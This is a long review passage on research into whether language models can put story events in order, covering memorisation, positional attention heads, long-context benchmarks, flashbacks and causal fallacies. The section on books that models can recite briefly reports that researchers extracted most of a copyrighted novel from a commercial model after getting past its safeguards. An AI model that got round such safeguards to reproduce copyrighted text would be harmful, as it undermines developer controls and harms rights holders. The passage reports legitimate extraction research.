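Researchers can avoid these gaps in the source text by testing order with historical events that a model can date. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about the simplest case, putting two events in order.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) asked models whether one event happened before another, using events from Wikipedia's pages for individual years. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The other models did better as the gap between the events grew, but even with gaps of 30 or 100 years, the largest improvement was 26%, for GPT-4. The paper concludes that models struggle to order events even when they can date them.

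GPT-4.1, by contrast, put every pair in the right order when Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested it. It was a newer model, and the researchers had removed every event it could not date. They also chose at most one event per year, while the other study included pairs from the same year, which require knowing the month or day. These differences could account for much of the disagreement, so it would be wrong to say that models in general cannot order two events they know.

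GPT-4.1 failed on longer lists. Beyond 20 events its tau also fell, to 0.81 for 50 events and 0.66 for 100. A tau of 0.66 means about 17% of pairs were in the wrong order, or roughly 840 of the 4,950 pairs in the list. The model therefore got the general order of the century's events right but couldn't put all of them in the correct sequence.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also tested events from the past two thousand years, mostly 50 to 200 years apart. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better on these than on events from the twentieth century. It got 55% of five-event lists exactly right, compared with 45%, and 20% of ten-event lists, compared with 10%. With 20 trials for each length, each difference is about two lists. It still got no list of 15 or more events exactly right.

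GPT-4.1 ordered the complete list of 43 United States presidents more accurately than a random selection of 15 or 20. Its tau fell from 0.96 for five presidents to 0.93 for 15, then rose to 0.99 for 35 and 1.00 for all 43. The researchers suggest that the weights store the full list as a unit and that the model has more trouble ordering only part of it.

The names the model added support this explanation. In the trials with all 43 names, it added someone 95% of the time. The only presidents missing from the list were Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whom the researchers had left out because their terms were not consecutive. A model reciting the familiar list would put them back in. This is probably why no trial counted as an exact match.

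A retelling is more like the random selection, because the model has to choose which events to include before it can arrange them. GPT-4.1 was worse at choosing than at arranging. When the researchers gave it the names of all 43 presidents and asked it to pick out and sort the 15 born in Ohio or Virginia, it never picked the right 15 in 100 trials. It included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time, although neither was born in those states.

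Thinking time removed most of these errors. At medium effort, GPT-5 chose and sorted perfectly. On the simpler task of sorting a given list of presidents, it made almost no mistakes even at low effort. At minimal effort it often missed the exact order, but its tau stayed at 0.94 or above. Without thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not reliably better than GPT-4.1.

This suggests that the information was already in the weights and that the models needed to think before answering to use it. But Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran the thinking tests only on presidents, who are listed in order in many documents, and not on the historical events. Most films have no such list, so the perfect scores don't show that a model can keep events in order when it retells a film from memory.

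### The pull of typical plots

If the weights contain only part of a story's order, the model still has to write something next. It will tend to write what usually happens in stories of that kind.

Caulfield blamed typical plots for some of the errors about *Working Girl*, and typical plots can also cause errors of order. In many stories, a promotion comes near the end as a reward, so a model that remembers Ben's promotion but not when it happens might put it after the crisis.

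Research on people's stories provides a way to measure this kind of predictability. Sap, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the narrative flow of imagined versus autobiographical stories*, defined a score called sequentiality. They used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each sentence was given the topic and the preceding sentences, and how probable it was given the topic alone:

sequentiality = [log p(sentence | topic, earlier sentences) − log p(sentence | topic)] / length of sentence

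They then averaged the scores over the story. The higher the average, the more the earlier sentences raise the likelihood of the next one.

The researchers collected thousands of short stories about remembered experiences and invented ones on the same topics. The invented stories scored higher on sequentiality. When people retold their real experiences several months later, their stories scored higher than they had the first time. Real life contains events that don't follow from what came before, and people's accounts seem to lose some of this irregularity over time.

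The study didn't test whether models do the same thing to films. Its stories came from people, and it used a language model only as a measuring instrument. But there is good reason to expect a similar effect. A model writes by choosing probable continuations, so when its memory of a film is weak, the most probable next event is the one that fits the preceding text and the genre. The result would read smoothly, and someone who had not seen the film would have no reason to doubt it.

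Knowing how plots usually go can also help a model order events correctly. In the *Mogambo* example, a little more attention to what usually happens would have prevented the error, because an animal's owner normally warns the visitor. Book-SORT shows the limits of this general knowledge, since models without access to the books could seldom tell which of two short passages came first. But major plot events, such as those leading from the hidden letter to the confession, constrain one another far more than random sentences do. People usually ask for retellings at the level of major events, so that is where general knowledge is most useful and errors are hardest to notice.

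### Books that models can recite

For some famous books, a model's weights keep the order of events as well as the events themselves. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the first line of the first chapter, the model could generate nearly the whole book word for word.

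Commercial models can do this too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave models the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the same novel, nearly verbatim, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 70.3% without a workaround. GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue, and they recovered only 4%.

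If a model can reproduce a novel from beginning to end, its weights contain the full order in which the novel tells its events. Training can therefore preserve the order of a long story, which makes the failure of further training in Book-SORT look more like a result of limited exposure or of the kind of question asked.

Such books are exceptions, however. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, in whole or in part. Models have even less opportunity to memorize films, because much less text reproduces a film scene by scene than reproduces a best-selling novel.

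Reciting a book is also different from knowing which of two events came first. Each sentence of the novel helps the model produce the next, much as each president's name leads to the one after. A question about two distant events doesn't give the model a sentence to continue from. It would have to find both places in a text that it normally produces only from the beginning, and the work on reversal found this kind of access to be weak.

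Thinking time could close this gap for a short sequence, since the model can recite the list of presidents and find the two names in it. Reciting a whole novel would take around 100,000 tokens, and some models would refuse to do it. A more practical approach is for the model to recall a chapter list or detailed summary and work from that, but the order will be only as accurate as that list or summary.

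## Finding the order when the full text is in front of the model

When the full text of a story is in the context, a model doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the story in training. In the Book-SORT test, Llama 3 8B put two passages in the correct order 93% of the time when Pink and colleagues gave it a short excerpt containing both. Models judge order less accurately when the context contains a whole novel.

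### Two passages from *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses Agatha Christie's novel to study how models make this judgment. The researchers put the whole book, about 93,000 tokens, into the context of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They then gave the models two 50-word passages copied from the book and asked which had appeared first. The models had to answer immediately.

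The researchers asked about each of 296 pairs of passages twice, with the labels A and B swapped, so a preference for one letter couldn't affect the result. They also removed chapter numbers, dates and similar clues from the text. For comparison, 97 people who had finished the novel within the past 30 days each judged about ten pairs from memory, for a total of 990 judgments.

People and models both showed the distance effect. Their accuracy was near chance for passages close together, and the models reached at least 70% for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance. The larger model did better than people when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

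The distance effect is surprising because a model that has the whole text could look up both passages and compare their exact locations, which would work equally well at any distance. Its errors look more like those of a person who remembers only roughly where each scene came. In a retelling, such rough estimates would mostly cause swaps between neighboring events, such as Ben's promotion and the sale of the desk.

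Length probably explains part of the difference between 93% in a short excerpt and roughly 70% for distant passages in a novel. But the two experiments also used different models and books, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to length.

### The shuffled novel

A model could judge order by working out from the plot which passage had to come first, or by using some record of where each passage stood in the text. To separate these possibilities, the researchers cut the novel into four-sentence blocks and made four versions with the blocks shuffled. They tested the models on 600 pairs from each version, always asking about the order in the shuffled text.

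If someone shuffled the story about the letter, the passage in which Carla blackmails Ana might come before the one in which Ana hides the letter. A model that reasoned from the plot would then wrongly answer that Ana hid the letter first. Over many pairs, plot logic would give the right answer only about half the time.

Shuffling hardly changed the models' accuracy. The distance effect remained, and neither model did significantly worse at any distance than it had on the original novel. This is good evidence that the models relied mainly on where the passages appeared in the text. They were also unlikely to be recalling the novel from training, since they almost certainly hadn't trained on the shuffled versions.

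The test is weaker evidence about plot logic in general. The Book-SORT results without the text showed that plot logic seldom settles the order of two short passages, so the models could lose little accuracy when shuffling made it useless. They might rely on it more when ordering major events.

A record of position in the text gives only the order in which events are told. To work out the order in which they happened in a film with flashbacks, a model would need other information.

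### How the models recover a position

Pink and colleagues then looked for this record inside the models, focusing on attention, the process by which a model uses information from earlier tokens when it handles the current one. A component called an attention head gives each earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 100%. The head averages the information stored for those tokens, weighted by share, and passes the result on. When the model processes "it" in "Carla bought the desk because she liked it", a head might give most of its attention to "desk". A model has hundreds of heads or more, arranged in layers.

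The researchers first gave the models a text with no story, a sequence of 60,000 random English nouns. They divided it into 1,200 passages. For each head, they found the direction along which the numbers associated with the passages varied most. A passage's place along that direction is a single number, so the researchers could sort the passages by it and use Kendall's tau to compare the result with the true order. They then checked whether the same direction put passages in order in the shuffled novels and in a transcript of the British House of Commons.

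In each model, one head stood out from all the others. The process appears to work as follows:

1. As the model reads the book, it stores information about each passage, including a number that roughly tracks the passage's position.
2. When the question repeats a passage, the head gives much of its attention to the place where that passage first appeared. The share averaged 64% in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one.
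3. This brings back the position number stored there. Once the model has recovered the numbers for both passages, it can use them to judge which came first.

Finding such a signal doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers altered the head's output while the model processed the two passages in the question, and left its reading of the book alone:

new output = o + (α − 1)(o · w)w

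Here o is the head's original output, w is the direction that carries position, and o · w measures how much of the position signal the output contains. The factor α scales that signal. A value of 0 removes the signal, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything higher amplifies it.

Removing the signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models. This left them near chance on average, because their accuracy over all distances had not been far above 50%. The researchers tried the same removal on every head in the smaller model and found only one that the model needed for high accuracy. In the larger model, they tested 180 heads and found that removing the corresponding signal from some other heads improved accuracy, which they take as a sign of interference between heads.

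Amplifying the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. The model therefore seems to have had more information about order than it normally used.

The models probably learned this signal during training. It remained when the researchers switched off the part of the smaller model that explicitly encodes each token's position, and an untrained version of the model had very little of it.

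### From two passages to a retelling

Both Llama models are old, and small by current standards. The researchers found a similar head in two other small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using texts of only 8,000 tokens. Removing the head reduced accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. These results make it less likely that the head is unique to Llama, but they can't show how a much larger model judges order, or what happens when a model has time to think.

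Another experiment was slightly closer to a retelling. The smaller Llama model had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. Its tau was 0.63 when the passages came from a 500-word excerpt and 0.31 when they came from a 25,000-word excerpt. Four passages form six pairs, so the model ordered about 4.9 pairs correctly on average in the short excerpt and 3.9 in the long one, compared with an average of three for guessing.

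Removing the head's contribution lowered tau to 0.54 in the short excerpt and 0.11 in the long one. The head seems to matter most in long texts, while other parts of the model may contribute more in short ones. Pink and colleagues call this result preliminary because it comes from one model and one book.

Even ordering four passages is much easier than retelling a story. The question supplies the exact words of each passage, so the head can match them to the text. In a retelling, the model has to choose the events itself, describe them in new words and decide which comes next. The position signal might help, but the experiments didn't test whether models use it when retelling.

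### How people retell a scrambled story

People and models may also reach similar accuracy in different ways. Pink and colleagues thought it infeasible to have people read a whole shuffled novel, but Georgiou, Can and colleagues tested people on short scrambled stories (*Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, 2024).

The researchers had a language model write stories in the style of spoken accounts of dramatic personal experiences. The eight stories they used ranged from 18 to 130 clauses. About 200 people read each story, and roughly half of them retold it. The rest saw individual clauses and judged whether each had been in the story. Another group did the same tasks with stories whose clauses were in random order.

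Some of the clauses in the second task were plausible inventions, which let the researchers correct for guessing:

share remembered = (hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms)

Recognizing a real clause is a hit, and accepting an invented one is a false alarm. If people recognized 80% of the real clauses and accepted 20% of the invented ones, the estimate would be (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%.

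Scrambling a story barely changed this estimate, but people retold much less of the story. They could still recognize most of the clauses but couldn't recall as many on their own. Similarly, a model could answer questions about individual events correctly and still leave many of them out of a retelling.

People who had read an intact story mostly retold it from beginning to end. Those who had read a scrambled version tended to retell it in an order closer to the original, which they had never seen. They seem to have used the meaning of the clauses to rebuild the story, much as *Memento* viewers in Antony and colleagues' study followed causal links and story order.

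This is quite different from how the two Llama models judged order in a shuffled novel, but people had to retell the stories, while the models only had to choose between two passages. A model might also drift toward a more sensible order if asked to retell a scrambled story, which would help a user who wants the story order but not one who wants the telling order.

### Events in the middle

A model that overlooks part of the text can get a retelling wrong before it has to put any events in order. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the context, and much worse when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, that tokens at either end receive too much attention regardless of their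 meaning.

This weakness has become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document among five positions. In English, the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, all without thinking time. With 500 questions at each position, 2.1 points is about ten questions. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Li and colleagues conclude that models with thinking time are nearly immune to these effects.

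*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the structure of this type of model makes the weakness inevitable. The paper derives the weakness mathematically from how information flows through a model before any training. It also finds that the middle becomes relatively weaker during the first 100 training steps. But a bias at the start of training need not cause many errors in the finished model, and the small gaps for DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 suggest that it often doesn't. The paper leaves open whether special training could overcome the bias.

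Some recent models still fail badly on other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other material in a context of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 answered 40% correctly and MiMo-v2-Flash 22%. When the researchers added a second copy at the end, all nine models tested scored within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

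This experiment moved the task itself, so we can infer little from it about what happens when a user attaches a screenplay and then asks for a retelling. In that case the instruction comes at the end, where the models did well, and only the events are in the middle. If a model did neglect the middle of the screenplay, it would most likely omit events, especially ones like Ben's promotion.

### Longer texts

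Fiction.liveBench tests how well models understand stories of different lengths. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for writers. The testers cut each story to several lengths while keeping the details needed for the answers. Answering the questions requires understanding chronology, what characters think and facts that the story only implies. The results combine these skills into one score for each length, so they don't show how well a model understands chronology alone.

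In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*. A later article in The Decoder reports that o3's accuracy fell sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro remained stable. The benchmark has so few questions that a single answer changes a score by about three points. Even so, these results show that by 2025 the best models could answer difficult questions about a story as long as a typical novel.

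Comparisons of models from 2026 use a different test, MRCR v2, on much longer texts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes it as a test of whether a model can integrate information spread across long documents. In the version with eight "needles", a long conversation contains eight matching requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. A model that finds all eight can still fail if it loses track of their order.

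| Model | Length of context (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |

The scores for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article on a personal website. The other two come from *Context Window Lie*, a post on CodingFleet's company blog. Both sources are secondhand, and the test conditions may have differed. Still, the scores suggest that a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them reliably, and that a newer model can be worse at this than its predecessor.

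A million tokens is far more than most retellings need. The 151 film screenplays in the *STAGE* benchmark (2026) average about 30,000 words, or roughly 40,000 tokens. Only a long series of novels or many seasons of a television show would approach a million.

In other tests, models had trouble with shorter texts. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) asked models to summarize the plots of novels, describe their fictional worlds and work out how much time passes in the story. None of the seven leading models it tested stayed reliable beyond 64,000 tokens. o3's perfect score at 128,000 tokens came from a different kind of task. A question about one event may depend on a few scenes, whereas a plot summary or a count of the days draws on the whole book. Retelling a story is closer to the second kind of task.

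*LongBench Pro* (2026) also finds that most models can't make full use of the context lengths their developers advertise. Thinking time improved results substantially, but mainly in models trained to use it. Telling other models to think helped little and sometimes made their results worse.

### Whole novels and screenplays

*Attention Flows* (2026) compares people's summaries of 150 novels with summaries by models, some of which had the full text. It matches the sentences of each summary to chapters of the novel. The models' summaries differed systematically from people's in style and in how they drew on the novels. The second difference is about coverage, and a summary can emphasize unusual chapters while keeping every event in order.

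*STAGE* tests more directly whether models can follow a film as it unfolds. The models it tests include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark also has a second version of each screenplay with different names, which helps show how much a model benefits from recognizing a famous film.

One of its tasks is to identify what changed between scenes, when it changed and what followed. The researchers asked each question five times, and the answers could vary between attempts even when a search program had supplied all the scenes needed.

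Another task has the model update its account of a character as the film goes on. The researchers give the model either a correct account of the character so far or the account it wrote at the previous stage. When the model built on its own accounts, it progressively left out earlier developments, which the researchers call "silent forgetting". A model that retold the film about the letter this way could drop Ben's promotion from an early account and have no record of it by the time it reached Ana's confession.

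## Mistaking the order of telling for the order of events, and order for cause

A model can interpret every sentence of a story correctly and still put the events in the wrong order. The position signal that Pink and colleagues found in two Llama models gives only the order in which events are told. In a story with flashbacks, the model also has to detect where the text goes back in time and work out how far back each jump goes.

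### The plot with the confession first

Suppose the story about the letter is told this way:

"Ana confessed to Ben. Months earlier, she had hidden a letter in a desk. Ben got a promotion. He sold the desk, and Carla, who bought it, found the letter and blackmailed Ana."

Only "months earlier" and "had hidden" show that the story has gone back in time. English writers often mark the start of a flashback like this and then return to the ordinary past tense. The sentence about the sale doesn't show that the sale happened before the confession, so the reader has to remember that the flashback is still going on.

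A model retelling this version could make two errors. One is to list the confession as the first event. All six events would be correct, but tau against the story order would be only 0.33.

The other error is to treat the confession as the cause of what comes next in the text. A model might write that Ben sold the desk because Ana had told him about the letter. Ben sold the desk before he knew about the letter, and the confession is the last effect in the chain of events. The error is plausible because people do get rid of things for such reasons, and no single sentence in the story rules it out.

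A confession is also hard to place in time because it involves two moments, when Ana speaks and when she did what she confesses to. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, handles this by moving each remembered event back to when it happened and leaving the act of remembering in the present. For Ana, hiding the letter would move to the beginning and the confession would stay at the end. The benchmark also tracks flashbacks within flashbacks, opening a new level when one begins and closing it when the narrator returns.

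### Order of mention as a guide to time

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, call the first error "narrative bias", the tendency to assume that events happened in the order a text mentions them. They measured it with MATRES, a collection of texts in which annotators labeled the order of pairs of events. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

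GPT-3.5 scored 85.8 when the order of mention matched the order of events and 2.57 when it didn't. A program that always gave the order of mention as the order of events would show almost the same pattern.

Even in 2023, not every model did this. An early version of ChatGPT scored 37.6 on pairs that went against the order of mention, close to its 39.8 on all pairs. It relied less on the shortcut but was less accurate overall than GPT-3.5, which scored 53.3.

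### Causal stories told forward and in reverse

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested the second error, mistaking order for cause. They had a language model generate lists of events, then picked some at random and linked them into a chain where each event caused the next. The model then wrote one sentence for each link. In the forward version, the story started with the first link, and each sentence named the cause before its effect. In the reverse version, it started with the last link, and each sentence named the effect first.

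In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The reverse version states first that the wine tasting made the fundraiser possible, and then that the exhibition had led to the wine tasting. The text states both causes, so the reader only has to infer that the exhibition indirectly led to the fundraiser.

The researchers produced about 2,500 of these stories. To check that the stories were clear, some of the researchers read 100 of them and tried to reconstruct the chains without seeing the original chains, and succeeded 98% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B then answered questions about whether one event had directly or indirectly caused another.

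The paper plots the accuracy for each direction but doesn't list the figures. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones, where it often took the event mentioned first as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference, and nor did showing it solved examples, even though one of them was a story told in reverse.

Accuracy on the reverse stories also tended to fall as the chains grew longer. The researchers suggest that models rely more on shortcuts in longer stories. Part of the decline may simply be due to the number of steps, since two events in a long chain can be many links apart and the model has to follow every link.

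Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o and Llama on more realistic material. They took chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other websites. A model wrote new sentences about these links for the "semi-synthetic" stories. For the "real-world" stories, the researchers joined the original sentences from the web, after a model had checked that neighboring sentences followed logically. Accuracy was again lower when stories told events in reverse order, and it fell substantially in the longest chains.

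Some of this gap may come from badly written stories. One reverse story, about a woman whose bankruptcy ruined her credit, has nearly the same sentence about her anger three times. A real-world version of the same chain moves from a description of a workplace bully to an advertisement for loans. The fully synthetic stories are better evidence, because people could reliably work out their chains.

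### When the story conflicts with prior knowledge

The models had similar trouble with stories that contradicted what they had learned in training. In one synthetic example, a woman's stressful job makes her lose sleep, and the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful. The job therefore indirectly makes her happier in the story, but a model that relied on general knowledge would answer that it doesn't.

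About 5% of the relations in CauseNet also conflicted with GPT-4o's general knowledge. The researchers collected 100 stories that contained such relations and 100 that did not, all told in the forward direction:

| Stories | Question only | With step-by-step reasoning | Using the model's own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Semi-synthetic, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
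| Real-world, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real-world, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

These figures may exaggerate how often GPT-4o ignored the story. Many of the questions were about indirect causes, such as whether eroding stream banks led to higher prices. Someone could accept every step between the two events and still hesitate to call the first a cause of the last. But the prompt asked for an answer according to the story, and the model gave the expected answer far more often when that answer agreed with general knowledge.

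In a retelling, this kind of error would make an unusual plot more typical. If the film gave Ben an odd reason for selling the desk, a model could read that reason and still replace it with a more ordinary one.

### Writing out the causal graph

The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers asked the model to write out the whole chain of causes and took the answer for each pair of events directly from that chain. With this method, GPT-4o did about as well on the synthetic reverse stories as on the forward ones, and its accuracy stayed high in longer stories.

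The gain disappeared when the researchers gave the chain back to the model along with the reverse story and repeated the question. The prompt explained that each event in the chain was a cause of every event after it, so the model only had to check which event came first in the chain. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the chain makes the model reason about the whole story, and that it returns to its shortcut when it is given the story again.

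The format of the task probably helped too. Unlike the plain questions, the prompt for the CauseNet stories supplied all the events and stated that they formed a single chain. A single chain also can't contain contradictory answers. Even so, GPT-4o must have understood most of the sentences to build the right chains from reverse stories, yet its answers to individual questions often disagreed with the chain it had written.

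The plot about the letter doesn't form a single chain. Carla finds the letter because Ana hid it and because Ben sold the desk, so two causes meet in one event, and the promotion has no causal link to anything:

- Ana hides the letter → Carla finds it
- Ben sells the desk → Carla finds the letter
- Carla finds the letter → Carla blackmails Ana
- Carla blackmails Ana → Ana confesses
- Ben gets a promotion (no link)

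If a prompt required a single chain of all six events, the model would have to invent a cause or an effect for the promotion. Yamin and colleagues tested stories in which chains of causes branched or merged. The models did slightly worse on these than on simple chains, and writing out the causal graph didn't significantly help.

Real texts are even harder for models. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that models had trouble extracting causal graphs even when the text named the events clearly. F1 for the texts that named the fewest events was about half that for the texts that named the most. Films often leave causes unstated, so a model's causal graph of a screenplay could itself contain errors.

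### Learning the shortcut in training

Models can also learn false causes from the order of words in their training data. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on statements about 100 invented events with names such as "event67". The names had no meaning, so the model couldn't use general knowledge about what causes what.

One copy of the model trained on sentences that mentioned the earlier event first, such as "X preceded Y". Another trained on sentences that mentioned it second, such as "Y followed X". Both sets of sentences describe the same order in time. The researchers then measured whether each copy rated "X caused Y" as more probable than the reverse or no causal link. They worded the options in two ways:

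| Wording in training | Chose X as the cause when the test said "X causes Y" | Chose X as the cause when the test said "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model kept the two events in the order it had seen them, regardless of what the sentence meant. After training on "X preceded Y", it preferred "X causes Y" in one version of the test and "X is caused by Y" in the other. This is more like the one-directional learning that Berglund and colleagues found than like a mistaken belief about causes.

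Larger versions of Llama 2 did the same. Varying the wording worked better, and the effect became much weaker when as few as 10% of the training sentences used the opposite order.

When the earlier and later events were mentioned first equally often, the model usually inferred correctly that a later event had not caused an earlier one. But it also tended to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the *post hoc* fallacy. All three sizes of the model made this error more often than chance, and the largest made it most often. Adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause one another reduced the error, even for pairs the statements didn't cover.

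This experiment concerns further training, not reading a story in context, and most events in a film mean more than "event67". Ben's promotion is the closest equivalent in the plot about the letter, because its only link to the sale is that it came first. The false explanation that he sold the desk because the promotion came with a new office is the same fallacy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have directly repeated the forward and reverse experiment on recent reasoning models. Later work on related tasks shows that the problem has become smaller in some models but hasn't disappeared.

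Two papers from 2025 found similar weaknesses. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* tested models of the same generation as GPT-4o. Some did significantly worse when a text named the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, models still judged about half of the cause-and-effect pairs causal after the researchers reversed them. The paper notes that some of these answers may be defensible, because a pair without context can sometimes be causal in both directions.

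The most recent evidence, from Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, concerns time rather than cause. They wrote 360 short narratives and labeled the time relation between every pair of events in each. They then gave five models each story with a list of its events and asked for the same labels. Four of the models had thinking time set to medium. The fifth, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers.

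In 23.9% of the pairs in which one event came before the other, the story mentioned the later event first. The list sometimes did so as well, which let the researchers separate the two influences:

- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right about 91% to 92% of the time when at most one of the two orders was misleading. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%.
- GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern and fell to 71%.
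- Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite depended mainly on the list. When the list put the later event first, it was right 38% of the time or less, whatever order the story used.

These accuracies cover only the pairs that a model answered in a usable format. They can't be compared directly with GPT-3.5's score of 2.57 on different texts, but the two stronger models clearly did not just follow the order of mention. The Gemini result suggests another source of error. A user who lists a film's events out of order in a question may get the same wrong order back.

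Most of the wrong answers on pairs told in reverse followed the order of telling, about three in four for DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. In one analysis, the effect of misleading order was statistically significant for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen3.7-Flash, but not for GPT-6-Luna. The researchers haven't measured how well different people agree on the labels, and each model did the task only once. The models were also inexpensive (the whole run cost about $9), and the best available might do better.

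Flashbacks in video look harder for models. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long videos, has a separate set of event relations that depart from chronological order. Five of the seven models tested scored an F1 of zero on this set. The best, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, scored 28.57, while larger or newer models that had done better on ordinary event relations scored zero. A score of zero doesn't show whether a model reversed the events or failed to connect them at all, but it suggests that letting these models watch a film would not by itself solve the problem of flashbacks.

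### Contradictions between judgments about order

Someone who doesn't know the story can still check whether a model's judgments about order are consistent. If Ana hides the letter before Ben sells the desk, and Ben sells the desk before Carla finds the letter, then Ana must hide the letter before Carla finds it. A model that accepts the first two statements but denies the third has described an impossible sequence.

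There are eight sets of answers to the three before-or-after questions about three events, and two of them are contradictory in this way. With five events there are ten questions and 1,024 sets of answers, of which only 120 describe a possible order. Someone who answered at random would contradict themselves 88% of the time.

Two judgments about the order of events sometimes determine a third, and *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (2024) lists the rules for combining them. If A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. But if A is before B and B is after C, A and C could be in any order. Ana hides the letter before the sale, and the sale comes after Ben's promotion, so she could have hidden the letter before or after the promotion.

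Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured such contradictions in ten models, partly with short stories whose events have labeled temporal and causal relations. They asked about events two at a time, sampled groups of five events and counted the groups with no contradiction. Results for four of the models on these stories were:

| Model | Agreement with human labels | Groups without contradiction | Groups without contradiction, with step-by-step reasoning |
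|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 73.5% | 93.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.3% | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.9% | 88.4% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 60.2% | 97.2% | 81.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning made all ten models less consistent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a slightly different standard each time it reasons about a new pair. These models were not trained to use thinking time as current reasoning models are, so the result may not hold for current ones.

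Phi-3-mini contradicted itself least of the ten models but agreed least with the human labels. A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, a model that always followed the order of telling would never contradict itself, because that order is also a possible sequence of events. It could put Ana's confession before the other five events, and all its judgments would still fit together.

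Models can also give contradictory answers about the order of a single pair of events. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) replaced "before" with "after" in yes-or-no questions, which should reverse the answer. Even a model much more consistent than the others gave the same answer to both versions about 27% of the time.

Sakhawat and colleagues had each model judge every pair of events in both directions. DeepSeek's two answers contradicted each other for 0.3% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna's for 6.4%, Gemini's for 21.3% and Qwen's for 37.6%. DeepSeek's answers were also contradictory for only 0.12% of groups of three events, but 24.7% of its answers disagreed with the researchers' labels. The labels themselves contradicted one another in 32 of the 360 stories.

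The researchers then used a program to change each model's answers as little as possible until they were all compatible. This hardly affected DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it had answered. Its errors rarely came from failing to combine two correct judgments. Among its errors on events at least two sentences apart, only 4.4% involved a pair whose relation followed from two other pairs it had judged correctly. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models mainly misread the relations in the text. If a model misses the start of the flashback, making its answers compatible can't recover the place of Ana's confession.

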